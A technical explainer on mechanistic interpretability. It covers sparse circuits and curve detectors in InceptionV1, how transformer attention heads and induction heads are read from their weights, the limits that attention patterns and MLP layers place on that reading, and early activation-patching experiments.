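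Pruning is one way to estimate how much of a network a function needs. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* removed connections and measured how well the remaining circuit could stand in for the original output unit. The median circuit needed only 5 per cent of its connections to reach 85 per cent of the unpruned score. This gives some hope that most weights can be ignored, though the connections that suffice need not be the largest. Removing connections often raised the score, which peaked at a median of 188 per cent of the unpruned level with about 13 per cent of connections left. The paper suggests that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways. If so, a pruned circuit can reproduce a category's detector but omit the inhibition that keeps it from interfering with other detectors.

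Olah and colleagues hoped to remove the ambiguity of polysemantic neurons, either by training networks without them or by "unfolding" an existing network into pure features. They also planned to test the dog-head circuit more fully by editing its weights.

### The missing curve detectors

Sparse autoencoders later gave researchers a way to attempt the unfolding. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained one on each of five early layers. An autoencoder of this kind approximates a layer's activations x as

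x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. A penalty on the activations keeps most of them at zero. Gorton trained on 5 billion activations from ImageNet photographs, favouring positions where the network responded strongly. In mixed3b she used only the branch with 5×5 convolutions, where most of the curve detectors are, and allowed eight times as many features as the branch has neurons.

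She then showed the network drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded at orientations where that family had no neuron. The 2020 article had already pointed out these gaps, two large and several smaller, and explained them partly by "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations.

Gorton examined one of these, neuron 359. It split mainly into two single-curve features and one feature that still responded to both curves. She suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. The double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger, as expected if the neuron stores two separate curve features in superposition. Neurons that the researchers had already catalogued under another name therefore probably contained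 at least some of what the neuron account lacked.

The original curve neurons still detect curves, and these results don't contradict their grids. However, the list of nodes was incomplete, so someone tracing how later layers use curves would have missed every connection to the omitted nodes. Gorton's features can in principle complete the list, and the formula n₁Wn₂ᵀ then gives the weights between them. But her evidence, again mainly dataset examples and feature visualizations, concerns what the features respond to. It also depends more on data, because the features themselves now come from activations.

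She calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. For a later appendix, she trained autoencoders on all the branches of mixed3b together and found that many features were spread across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), a follow-up, gives examples of features that are spread across layers as well. A grid between two adjacent layers can show only part of such a feature.

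The more recent *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata coauthored, questions whether a list of curve detectors is the right description. It argues that the neurons and Gorton's features are both slices of one continuous object. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues trained autoencoders whose basic unit is a block of several directions instead of a single one. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation, and its activity traced a closed loop as the curve turned.

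A little trigonometry shows how a few dimensions can serve many detectors. Suppose a layer represents a curve at angle θ by the two numbers cos θ and sin θ. A neuron that weights them by cos φ and sin φ receives

cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ = cos(θ − φ)

which is largest when the curve's angle is φ. Any number of detectors, at any angles, can read from the same two numbers. Their tuning would be broad, and adding terms in 2θ and 3θ makes it sharper. In the block that Fel and colleagues found, the terms in θ, 2θ and 3θ carried 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The second term is unchanged when a curve turns by 180 degrees, which they say explains why some families of curve neurons repeat at 180 degrees instead of 360.

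An autoencoder built from blocks is more likely to find blocks, so the loop is not conclusive by itself. On artificial data made by adding up known shapes, the block method recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent. This shows that the method works when the data have the structure it assumes, but not whether InceptionV1's activations have that structure. The weights in the curve circuit offer some independent support, because they depend mainly on the angle between two detectors, as they should if the detectors are samples of one continuous variable. If so, the ten neurons and the gaps between them reflect where the network happened to sample that variable.

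## Attention-only transformers read from their weights, 2021

Reading InceptionV1's weights depended on names that researchers had to find for its neurons. A language model's inputs and outputs are text, so multiplying its weights together from input to output gives a table whose rows and columns are already labeled with words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed how to do this for small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Olah led the project at the AI company Anthropic.

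### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in these models). At each position in a text, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

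The embedding matrix W_E first gives each token a vector, typically of 768 numbers in the models studied. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the final totals into logits.

In between, attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP layer consists of neurons much like those in InceptionV1 and processes each position separately.

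Elhage and colleagues trained models with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. They had made little progress in understanding MLP layers and called this a major weakness, since those layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They also left out layer normalization, which rescales the stream whenever a layer takes input from it. Most of that operation can be merged into the neighbouring weights, except for one scaling factor that depends on the input, which the formulas below omit.

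### Virtual weights

Suppose an early layer adds W_O a to the stream, where a is the layer's internal activations, and a later layer gets its input by multiplying the stream by W_I. If x is everything else in the stream, the later layer receives

W_I (x + W_O a) = W_I x + W_I W_O a

The product W_I W_O describes the direct connection between the two layers, no matter how many other layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights. The residual stream has no nonlinearity of its own, so these weights are exact apart from the scaling factor, unlike the expanded weights of InceptionV1, which ignore nonlinearities.

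The individual numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning. If we rotate the stream by a matrix R and adjust the weights to compensate, every number in it changes but the model behaves the same. The virtual weights don't change either, because (W_I Rᵀ)(R W_O) = W_I W_O. The stream also carries information to later layers from many more neurons than it has dimensions, about 100 times as many halfway through a standard 50-layer transformer. For both reasons, the researchers preferred to study products of weight matrices.

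### The two halves of an attention head

For each position i, a head computes a set of proportions Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. They determine how much it takes from each position j, up to and including i itself. To "attend" to a position is to give it a large proportion. The proportions come from comparing a query vector, computed at i, with a key vector, computed at j:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

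Here xᵢ is the residual stream at position i. A softmax over all the positions j turns the scores into proportions. The head also computes a value vector W_V xⱼ at every position, mixes these vectors in the same proportions, and multiplies the mixture by W_O:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The four weight matrices therefore affect the head's output only through two products. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head attends, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it adds to the stream when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, using "circuit" for a matrix instead of a subgraph of features. If two positions attend equally to the same earlier token, the head adds the same contribution from that token to both, regardless of why they attend to it.

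### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

A model with no layers computes the logits W_U W_E t, where t is a vector with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else. It can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

With one attention layer, the stream at position i is the embedding plus the output of every head h. Multiplying this sum by W_U gives

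logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion, because each term follows one route from input to output. The first term is the direct path from the current token, and each of the others passes through one head. Each column of the matrix W_U W_OVʰ W_E corresponds to a token and lists how much every logit would change if the head gave that token its full attention. The matrix W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E gives the head's attention score for each pairing of a current token with an earlier one, ignoring any effects of position.

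The rows and columns of both matrices correspond to tokens, so a reader can interpret an entry using only the weights and the vocabulary list. This comes close to the strictest standard of readability, which the InceptionV1 circuits did not meet.

The proportions Aʰᵢⱼ still depend on the text through a softmax, so the logits are not a linear function of the tokens. The researchers imagine running the model twice, recording the attention patterns in the first run and holding them fixed in the second. With frozen patterns, each logit is a weighted sum over the tokens. For example, if a head gives "keep" a proportion of 0.8, and "keep" has an OV entry of 5 for "mind", the head adds 4 to the logit of "mind". But the frozen pattern comes from one text, which is a large part of why attention limits what people can read from weights alone.

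### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

Combining the two matrices gives a table of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B change the logit of the next token C. Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries. One was "Israel … K" followed by "nes", which begins the name of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Others came from the way the vocabulary splits words. "Ralph" is one token with a leading space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without it. Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

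The table also explained a kind of error. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The reason is that its effect has the form

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

where a is the earlier token, b the current one and c the next. The attention depends on a and b, and the change to the logits depends on a and c, but nothing in the head depends on b and c together. Suppose the head gives "keep" a proportion of 0.5 from "in" and 0.25 from "at", and the OV entries of "keep" are 4 for "mind" and 6 for "bay".

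| | Change to "mind" | Change to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| keep … at | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 |

Whatever numbers we choose, one row is a multiple of the other, so the head can't favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". The direct path or another head could partly make up for this. The researchers said such bugs were very common in the expanded weights, though they didn't measure how much the bugs worsened the model's predictions. Reading the weights can reveal bugs that tests on ordinary text would miss, since a tester might never think to try "keep in bay".

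### Detecting copying from eigenvalues

Most of the large entries involved copying, in which attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying without inspecting the table. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a head's expanded OV matrix, a positive eigenvalue means that attending to a certain mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which matched what the researchers saw in the tables.

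They acknowledged that the measure isn't conclusive. A two-token example shows how it can fail:

```
                      attend to A    attend to B
change to logit A         -1              3
change to logit B         -2              4
```

Both eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are positive, yet attending to A lowers A's own logit. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average across tokens.

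Some such summary is necessary because the tables are enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV matrix has 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion entries, and each head has its own. In a typical head of these models, the W_O and W_V matrices that produce it together hold fewer than 100,000 weights. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they understood the one-layer model in the way one might understand a giant linear regression or a large database. Its algorithm was no longer a mystery, but nobody could hold the whole model in their head. The curve circuit was easier to summarize because one rule about relative angle described most of its grids.

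Individual entries can mislead too. A head may have a weight of zero for some pattern only because another head already handles it, and the QK scores for one current token aren't comparable with those for another.

### Three ways for heads to combine

In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads read from a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output. A first-layer head can therefore affect a second-layer head's queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call these effects Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the second-layer head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. If one head moves information from a noun to a verb and another moves it from the verb to the end of the sentence, the pair acts like one additional head, which the researchers call a virtual attention head.

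To find out which heads combine, they computed a score from the weights. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK W′_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W′_OV‖)

where W′_OV belongs to the first-layer head and W_QK to the second-layer head. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score for Q-composition uses W_QK transposed, and the score for V-composition uses the second head's W_OV.

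If a first-layer head adds to the stream along only one direction, and a second-layer head computes its keys from only one direction, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, in which case the first head does not affect the second head's keys. Real heads use 64 or more dimensions, and even random matrices overlap a little, so the researchers subtracted the score expected from random matrices of the same shape.

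"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" includes a diagram of how attention heads compose in a two-layer model. The diagram shows only K-composition, all of it from one first-layer head to several second-layer heads. On text, the first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. The paper called the second-layer heads induction heads.

### How an induction head works

When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's logit. In the random sequence "plum kite rope plum", the head attends from the second "plum" to "kite", so the model should predict "kite", although nothing about English suggests it.

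First, the previous-token head copies information about each token into the residual stream one position later. If "kite" follows "plum", the stream at "kite" then contains information about both tokens, stored along different directions. The induction head computes its keys from the information about the previous token and its query from the current token, so when the current token is "plum", it matches positions that come right after an earlier "plum".

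| Position | Token | Previous token, from layer 1 | Score from the final "plum" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start marker) | none | 4 |
| 1 | plum | (start marker) | 0 |
| 2 | kite | plum | 8 |
| 3 | rope | kite | 0 |
| 4 | plum | rope | 0 |

With these made-up scores, the softmax gives "kite" e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁴ + 3), or about 98 per cent of the attention. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "kite". At position 3, "rope" has not appeared before, so no key matches. The start marker gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or about 95 per cent of the attention, and the head adds almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues describe the same default to the start marker in their model.

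The minimal head described above doesn't fully perform the task as researchers often define it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses the string "baebcabebdea", whose last letter is "a". The correct answer is "b", the letter after the most recent earlier "a". But an "e" follows the first "a", so the minimal head would divide its attention equally between "e" and "b". It would need some preference for recent positions to get the answer right.

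A single layer has no convenient way to do this, because its key at "kite" depends only on "kite" and its position, not on the token before. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can solve the task.

### Checking the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues formed their hypothesis about what these heads do partly by looking at attention patterns on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They then tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

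Both tests involved running the model. The weights provided a separate check, because the proposed mechanism requires two matrices to have particular signs. The first is the part of the QK circuit that passes through the previous-token head:

W_Eᵀ W_QK W′_OV W_E

The K-composition term in an induction head's QK circuit compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. If it matches identical tokens, its eigenvalues should be mostly positive. The head's expanded OV matrix should also have mostly positive eigenvalues, because the head copies. All the induction heads were at the positive extreme on both measures. The researchers had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but they argued that the test wasn't circular because a large K-composition score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues.

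The researchers could not tell from the weights how much each path mattered to the model's predictions. To measure this for V-composition, they ran the model once to save its attention patterns, then reused those patterns in the later runs. In the second run, they saved each head's output but added none of it to the residual stream, so only the direct path reached the logits. In the third, they added these saved outputs in place of the new ones. Because the heads had computed the saved outputs from the embeddings alone, this run included each head's individual effect but no V-composition. Restoring V-composition improved the predictions only slightly, so the researchers set virtual attention heads aside for this model.

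Training experiments fit the same account. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a two-layer model on a synthetic task, then removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output but kept what they passed to the second layer. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compared predictions before and after the short period of training in which induction heads form. Models were worse afterwards at predicting a token that broke an earlier pattern, such as "rope" after the second "plum" in the sequence above, as one would expect if they had started to rely on induction.

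### The error in the composition diagram

After publication, the researchers found a bug in a library they had written to speed up calculations with large matrices. The trace of a product, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, stays the same if the two factors change places. The library applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, where it is invalid:

```
A = | 0  1 |     B = | 1  0 |     AB = | 0  0 |     BA = | 0  1 |
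    | 0  0 |         | 0  0 |          | 0  0 |          | 0  0 |
```

Both products have trace 0, but the norm of AB is 0 and the norm of BA is 1.

For an induction head, the faulty score measured roughly how much the head builds its query from the same directions that the previous-token head writes to. An induction head should do this, so the diagram highlighted induction and filtered out other composition. The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but also more composition elsewhere, mainly between two of the induction heads and another first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had already said that induction heads in other models can use more than the minimal mechanism.

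The bug makes the selection of heads a little more circular than it appeared in the paper, because the score used to pick them was already specific to induction. The argument about signs still holds, since the faulty score was still a norm and norms carry no sign. The claim that this model had only one kind of significant composition, from only one first-layer head, no longer holds. It rested entirely on a number computed from the weights, and no experiment on the running model had tested it for Q- and K-composition.

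Even when computed correctly, the score can miss connections. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, applied it to another two-layer attention-only model, in which two previous-token heads are linked to the strongest induction head. The score was high for only one of these two pairs, and relatively high for many unrelated pairs. They attribute such problems to the score giving more weight to directions in which the matrices are large, so that a few directions can dominate it. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores size and measures only how much two sets of directions overlap. If the output directions of one head and the key directions of another share exactly 10 of their 64 dimensions and are otherwise at right angles, its value is 10. The projection kernel was high for both linked pairs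 and low for the rest. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with MLP layers, it was also high between several previous-token heads and induction heads.

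## Why attention patterns and MLP layers limit the reading of weights alone

The induction head was readable from its weights partly because it depends on a first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token on any text. Few heads are so predictable. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues bring out the difference by writing a convolution, the basic operation of InceptionV1, in the same form as an attention layer:

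convolution: outputᵢ = Σᵥ Σⱼ Aᵛᵢⱼ Wᵥ xⱼ

attention layer: outputᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_OVʰ xⱼ

In the convolution, v runs over the offsets in the grid, such as "one up, two left", and Wᵥ holds the weights for that offset. Aᵛᵢⱼ is 1 if position j lies at offset v from position i, and 0 otherwise. A 5×5 convolution has 25 of these patterns, all fixed by the architecture before training. In an attention layer, each head has one pattern, which it computes from the input. *Transformers in Vision*, a 2021 survey, describes attention as a convolution with dynamic instead of static filters.

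In the curve circuit, a weight in the top left of a grid connected the same two relative positions in every photograph. An attention head's QK weights only set a rule for which positions to connect, so the connections vary from text to text.

Attention can reduce to convolution in special cases. *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2019) proved that a layer with K² heads can reproduce any K×K convolution. The construction sets the query and key weights that read a pixel's content to zero, so each head attends to one fixed offset. In the image models trained for the paper, heads in the early layers attended mainly by position, but deeper layers also attended by content. A language model might have a head that attends to the previous verb, which could be two words back or twenty, depending on the sentence.

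### How one more token changes a connection

Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0. The softmax gives the first token e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88 of the attention. If the text has a third token with a score of 4, the first token's share falls to e² / (e² + 1 + e⁴), or 0.12, although no weight has changed. If the first token's OV entry for some word is 5, that token's contribution to the word's logit through this head is 4.4 in the shorter text and only 0.6 in the longer one.

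The weights do fix the ratio between the attention the two tokens get. In both texts, the first token gets e² (about 7.4) times as much attention as the second, because the softmax divides both by the same total. For a first-layer head, we can therefore work out from the weights how much attention one token gets relative to another (ignoring position), but we need the rest of the text to know how much either one gets.

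In the second layer, even the ratio depends on the text. A second-layer head compares residual streams that already contain the first layer's output:

score(i, j) = (uᵢ + Σ_g oᵢᵍ)ᵀ W_QK (uⱼ + Σₕ oⱼʰ)

Here uᵢ is the token embedding at position i, and oᵢᵍ is what first-layer head g adds there. With 12 first-layer heads, each bracket has 13 terms, so the score is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 products. One involves only the two embeddings, 24 involve the output of one first-layer head, and 144 involve first-layer outputs on both sides. The minimal induction head uses only the product that pairs the embedding on the query side with the previous-token head's output on the key side.

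Every product except the one between embeddings includes at least one first-layer attention pattern. Suppose a second-layer head's score for some position is 6 times the attention that a first-layer head gives a certain token, and its score for a rival position is 0. If that attention is 0.88, the score is 5.3, and the second-layer head attends to the first position about 200 times as much as to the rival. If an extra token reduces the attention to 0.12, as in the example above, the score is 0.7 and the ratio is only about 2 to 1.

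### Counting the paths

The number of routes from the input tokens to the logits also multiplies with depth. At each layer, a path either passes through one of the heads or skips the layer. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, showed that a network with L attention layers and H heads per layer has

C(L, l) · Hˡ

paths that pass through exactly l heads, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l layers out of L. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two heads. They add up to 169 again, or 13², and in general the total is (1 + H)ᴸ.

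| Layers, with 12 heads each | Paths to the logits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 169 |
| 6 | 4.8 million |
| 12 | 23 trillion |

Each path combines a product of weight matrices, which are the same for every text, with a product of attention patterns, which vary with the text. A reader could in principle multiply out the weights of any path, but there are 23 trillion such products, too many for anyone to inspect.

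Most of these paths may not matter much. Dong and colleagues trained three small networks, each with six layers and two or three heads per layer, to memorize random labels, sort letters, and find which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. They then tested each network using only a random sample of paths of one length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing.

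That is encouraging for anyone who wants to read only the short paths, but the attention patterns in each isolated path came from the whole trained network. A path through one late head could therefore still depend on earlier heads for where it attended. For example, an induction head's route to the logits passes through a single head, so it counts as a short path, but the induction head would attend to the wrong places without the previous-token head.

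### Coordinates without names

In InceptionV1, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with single neurons. The residual stream has no such operation, so its individual coordinates need not mean anything. This is called having no privileged basis, and it is also true of queries, keys and values.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, using a 200-million-parameter model with a form of normalization that treats all directions alike. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse, and the loss (the model's average prediction error) hardly changed. Yet trained models don't use their coordinates evenly. In a typical layer of the standard version, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes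 took extreme values. If the directions were arbitrary, those values should have been spread across the coordinates.

These outliers are probably a by-product of training rather than a clue to what the coordinates mean. The researchers trained another model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates that the layers used for their own computations. The researchers tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it scales the update to each weight separately. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, reporting that no coordinates stood out in this way when a model with 12 million parameters was trained with plain gradient descent instead.

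Labels for features found in one model don't carry over to another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starting points. Sparse autoencoders trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than guessing the average would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, they explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The copies therefore seem to share much of their structure, but matching them up takes activations as well as weights.

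Virtual weights don't depend on the residual stream's coordinates, so they avoid the problem as long as we know what both ends of a path represent. With MLP layers, many paths start or end at neurons instead of tokens.

### What an MLP neuron does to a path

With the attention patterns frozen, an attention-only model is linear, so the logits are the sum of a separate contribution from each path. With an MLP neuron, the paths' contributions no longer simply add up. For example, a neuron that should fire on "New York" might receive 3 if the current token is "York", and 3 through an attention head if the previous token is "New". If its bias is −4, its total input is positive only when both tokens are present.

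| Text | From the current token | Through the head | Total with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| near York | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| New Delhi | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

To expand this neuron into separate paths, we would need one number for the effect of "New" and another for the effect of "York". The last two rows require both numbers to be 0, but in the first row they have to add up to 2. (The table uses a ReLU. The models in question use a smoother function, the GeLU, which gives about 1.95 and −0.16 instead of 2 and 0.)

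We could also freeze the neuron, treating it as an open gate on "New York" and a closed gate on "New Delhi". As with freezing the attention, this makes the model linear again, but only for one text at a time.

The alternative is to stop at the neuron and name it, as the researchers did in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues showed how to read the weights around such a neuron in a one-layer model. Ignoring normalization and biases, the inputs to the neurons at position i are

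W_I W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_I W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

where W_I holds the MLP layer's input weights. The matrix W_I W_E shows how much each token excites or inhibits each neuron directly, and W_I W_OVʰ W_E shows the same for tokens that head h attends to. If W_O here stands for the MLP layer's output weights, W_U W_O gives each neuron's effect on the logits. The "New York" neuron would have a large entry for "York" in the first matrix and a large entry for "New" in the matrix of a previous-token head. This resembles a neuron in a convolutional network, except that its weights come in one set per head instead of one per offset.

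The method depends on neurons that a person can name, and those proved scarce. The researchers had expected MLP neurons to be fairly easy to interpret, partly because a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. But they struggled to form hypotheses about any except those about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a note from February 2023, Olah cites work by Black and colleagues as significant evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic. He also mentions a neuron for the word "an", found by Miller and Neo, as a single interpretable exception.

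MLP layers hold two-thirds of the weights because they are wide. If the residual stream has d dimensions, the four matrices of an attention layer (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, counting all heads together) typically hold 4d² weights, while an MLP layer with 4d neurons holds 8d², half of them input weights and half output weights. Elhage and colleagues add that the readable share is probably less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers.

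Some neurons may also remove what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Their input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so they subtract what they detect, perhaps to free up space. A virtual weight between two distant layers can then be large even though little of the signal reaches the later layer.

### Scaling that depends on the input

Layer normalization adds a smaller complication. It divides by the standard deviation of the residual stream's coordinates, which differs from one input to the next, so a reader can't merge this step into the neighbouring weights as they can the others.

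Suppose the residual stream has four coordinates and a head writes (2, −2, 0, 0). Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation, which is √2, or about 1.41, so a later neuron that reads the first coordinate receives 2 / √2, or about 1.41. If another component also writes (0, 0, 6, −6), the standard deviation rises to √20, or about 4.47, and the neuron receives only 0.45. The second component cuts the head's effect on the neuron by more than two thirds without writing to the coordinate the neuron reads.

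Normalization scales every path through it by the same factor, so the weights still give the paths' relative sizes. Paths through different layers are harder to compare. Elhage and colleagues suggested training models with batch normalization, which uses fixed averages after training and can be merged completely into the weights. Normalization's division also affects experiments, since deleting one component changes the scale of everything else, which became one explanation of self-repair.

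### Weights that depend on other weights

Even where a path is exactly linear, a weight can mislead if its input usually occurs together with another. Suppose two heads attend to the same token on all ordinary text, and good predictions require them to add a total of 4 to some logit. Training could arrive at any of these solutions:

| OV entry of head A | OV entry of head B | Effect when both attend | Effect when only A attends |
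|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | −2 | 4 | 6 |

The three models behave identically on ordinary text, but someone who reads only head B would conclude that it ignores, supports or suppresses the pattern, depending on the model. Elhage and colleagues liken this to the difficulty of interpreting a regression with correlated variables. Reading both heads together gives the right total, but only someone who knows that the heads attend together will think to add them.

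*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a trained one-layer model whose MLP layer is replaced by a sparser network. One feature of that network fires strongly only on line breaks in repeated blocks of program code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, while the weight from the line-break token is among the weak positive ones. But position also affects the feature through the attention layer, and on real text this effect nearly cancels the direct one, leaving a roughly constant bias. The direct weights alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature detects position in the document, which barely affects when it fires.

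### Measuring paths by rerunning the model

A model has too many paths to remove one at a time. The rerunning test that Elhage and colleagues applied to V-composition is one case of a general algorithm that measures all paths of the same length together. Run 1 saves the attention patterns, which every later run reuses. Run 2 saves the heads' outputs but adds none of them to the residual stream. Each later run adds the outputs saved in the previous run and saves its own.

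Each run after the second adds paths that pass through one more head. In a simple example, the stream is a single number that starts at 1. Head 1 multiplies what it reads by 2, and head 2, in the next layer, multiplies what it reads by 3. The full model gives (1 + 2)(1 + 3) = 12, the sum of a direct path (1), two single-head paths (2 and 3) and one two-head path (6).

| Run | Added to the stream | Final value | New output of head 1 | New output of head 2 |
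|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 and 9 | 12 | 2 | 9 |

In run 3, head 2 reads 1 + 2 = 3 and computes 9, but the algorithm adds the 3 it saved in run 2. The single-head paths contribute 5, which is the rise in the final value from run 2 to run 3, and the two-head path contributes 6, which is the rise from run 3 to run 4. A 12-layer attention-only model would need at most 14 runs to cover all 23 trillion paths.

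The real algorithm compares losses instead of final values, and losses don't simply add together. It measures the benefit of the two-head paths as what they contribute once the shorter paths are in place. Splitting the single-head paths of the two-layer model by layer suggested that the second-layer heads were the ones to study.

Every run reuses the saved attention patterns, so the test also attributes work done in the first layer to second-layer heads. The previous-token head helps the model mainly by influencing where the induction heads attend, and the saved patterns already include that influence. Elhage and colleagues say that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition, but these variants would still measure importance only on the texts that someone chose to run.

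## Activation patching and the indirect-object circuit, 2020 to 2022

The rerunning algorithm measured the effect of whole groups of paths when a model processed ordinary text. Finding the components behind one behaviour required a more selective experiment. Researchers ran a model on two inputs that differed in one respect and copied an internal value from one run into the other, as in the toy car detector.

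### Gender bias, addition and facts

Researchers commonly studied a language model's activations by probing, or training a small classifier to predict some property of the text from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it. The main alternative was to test the model's predictions on specially written sentences, but this did not show which parts of the model produced the predictions.

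*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied a method from statistics to language models. The method separates the effect that a cause has through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, from the rest of its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin, the mediator, which may affect the disease too. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

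In a worked example from Vig and colleagues, a model given "The nurse said that" assigns a probability of 22.4 per cent to "she" and 3.1 per cent to "he", so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes on "man". If this doubled the ratio to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1.

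They tested attention heads in the same way, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In GPT-2 small, swapping the attention weights of only 10 heads had as large an effect as swapping those of all 144. This was encouraging for anyone hoping to find small circuits, although many of the other 134 heads also mattered because they reduced the effect.

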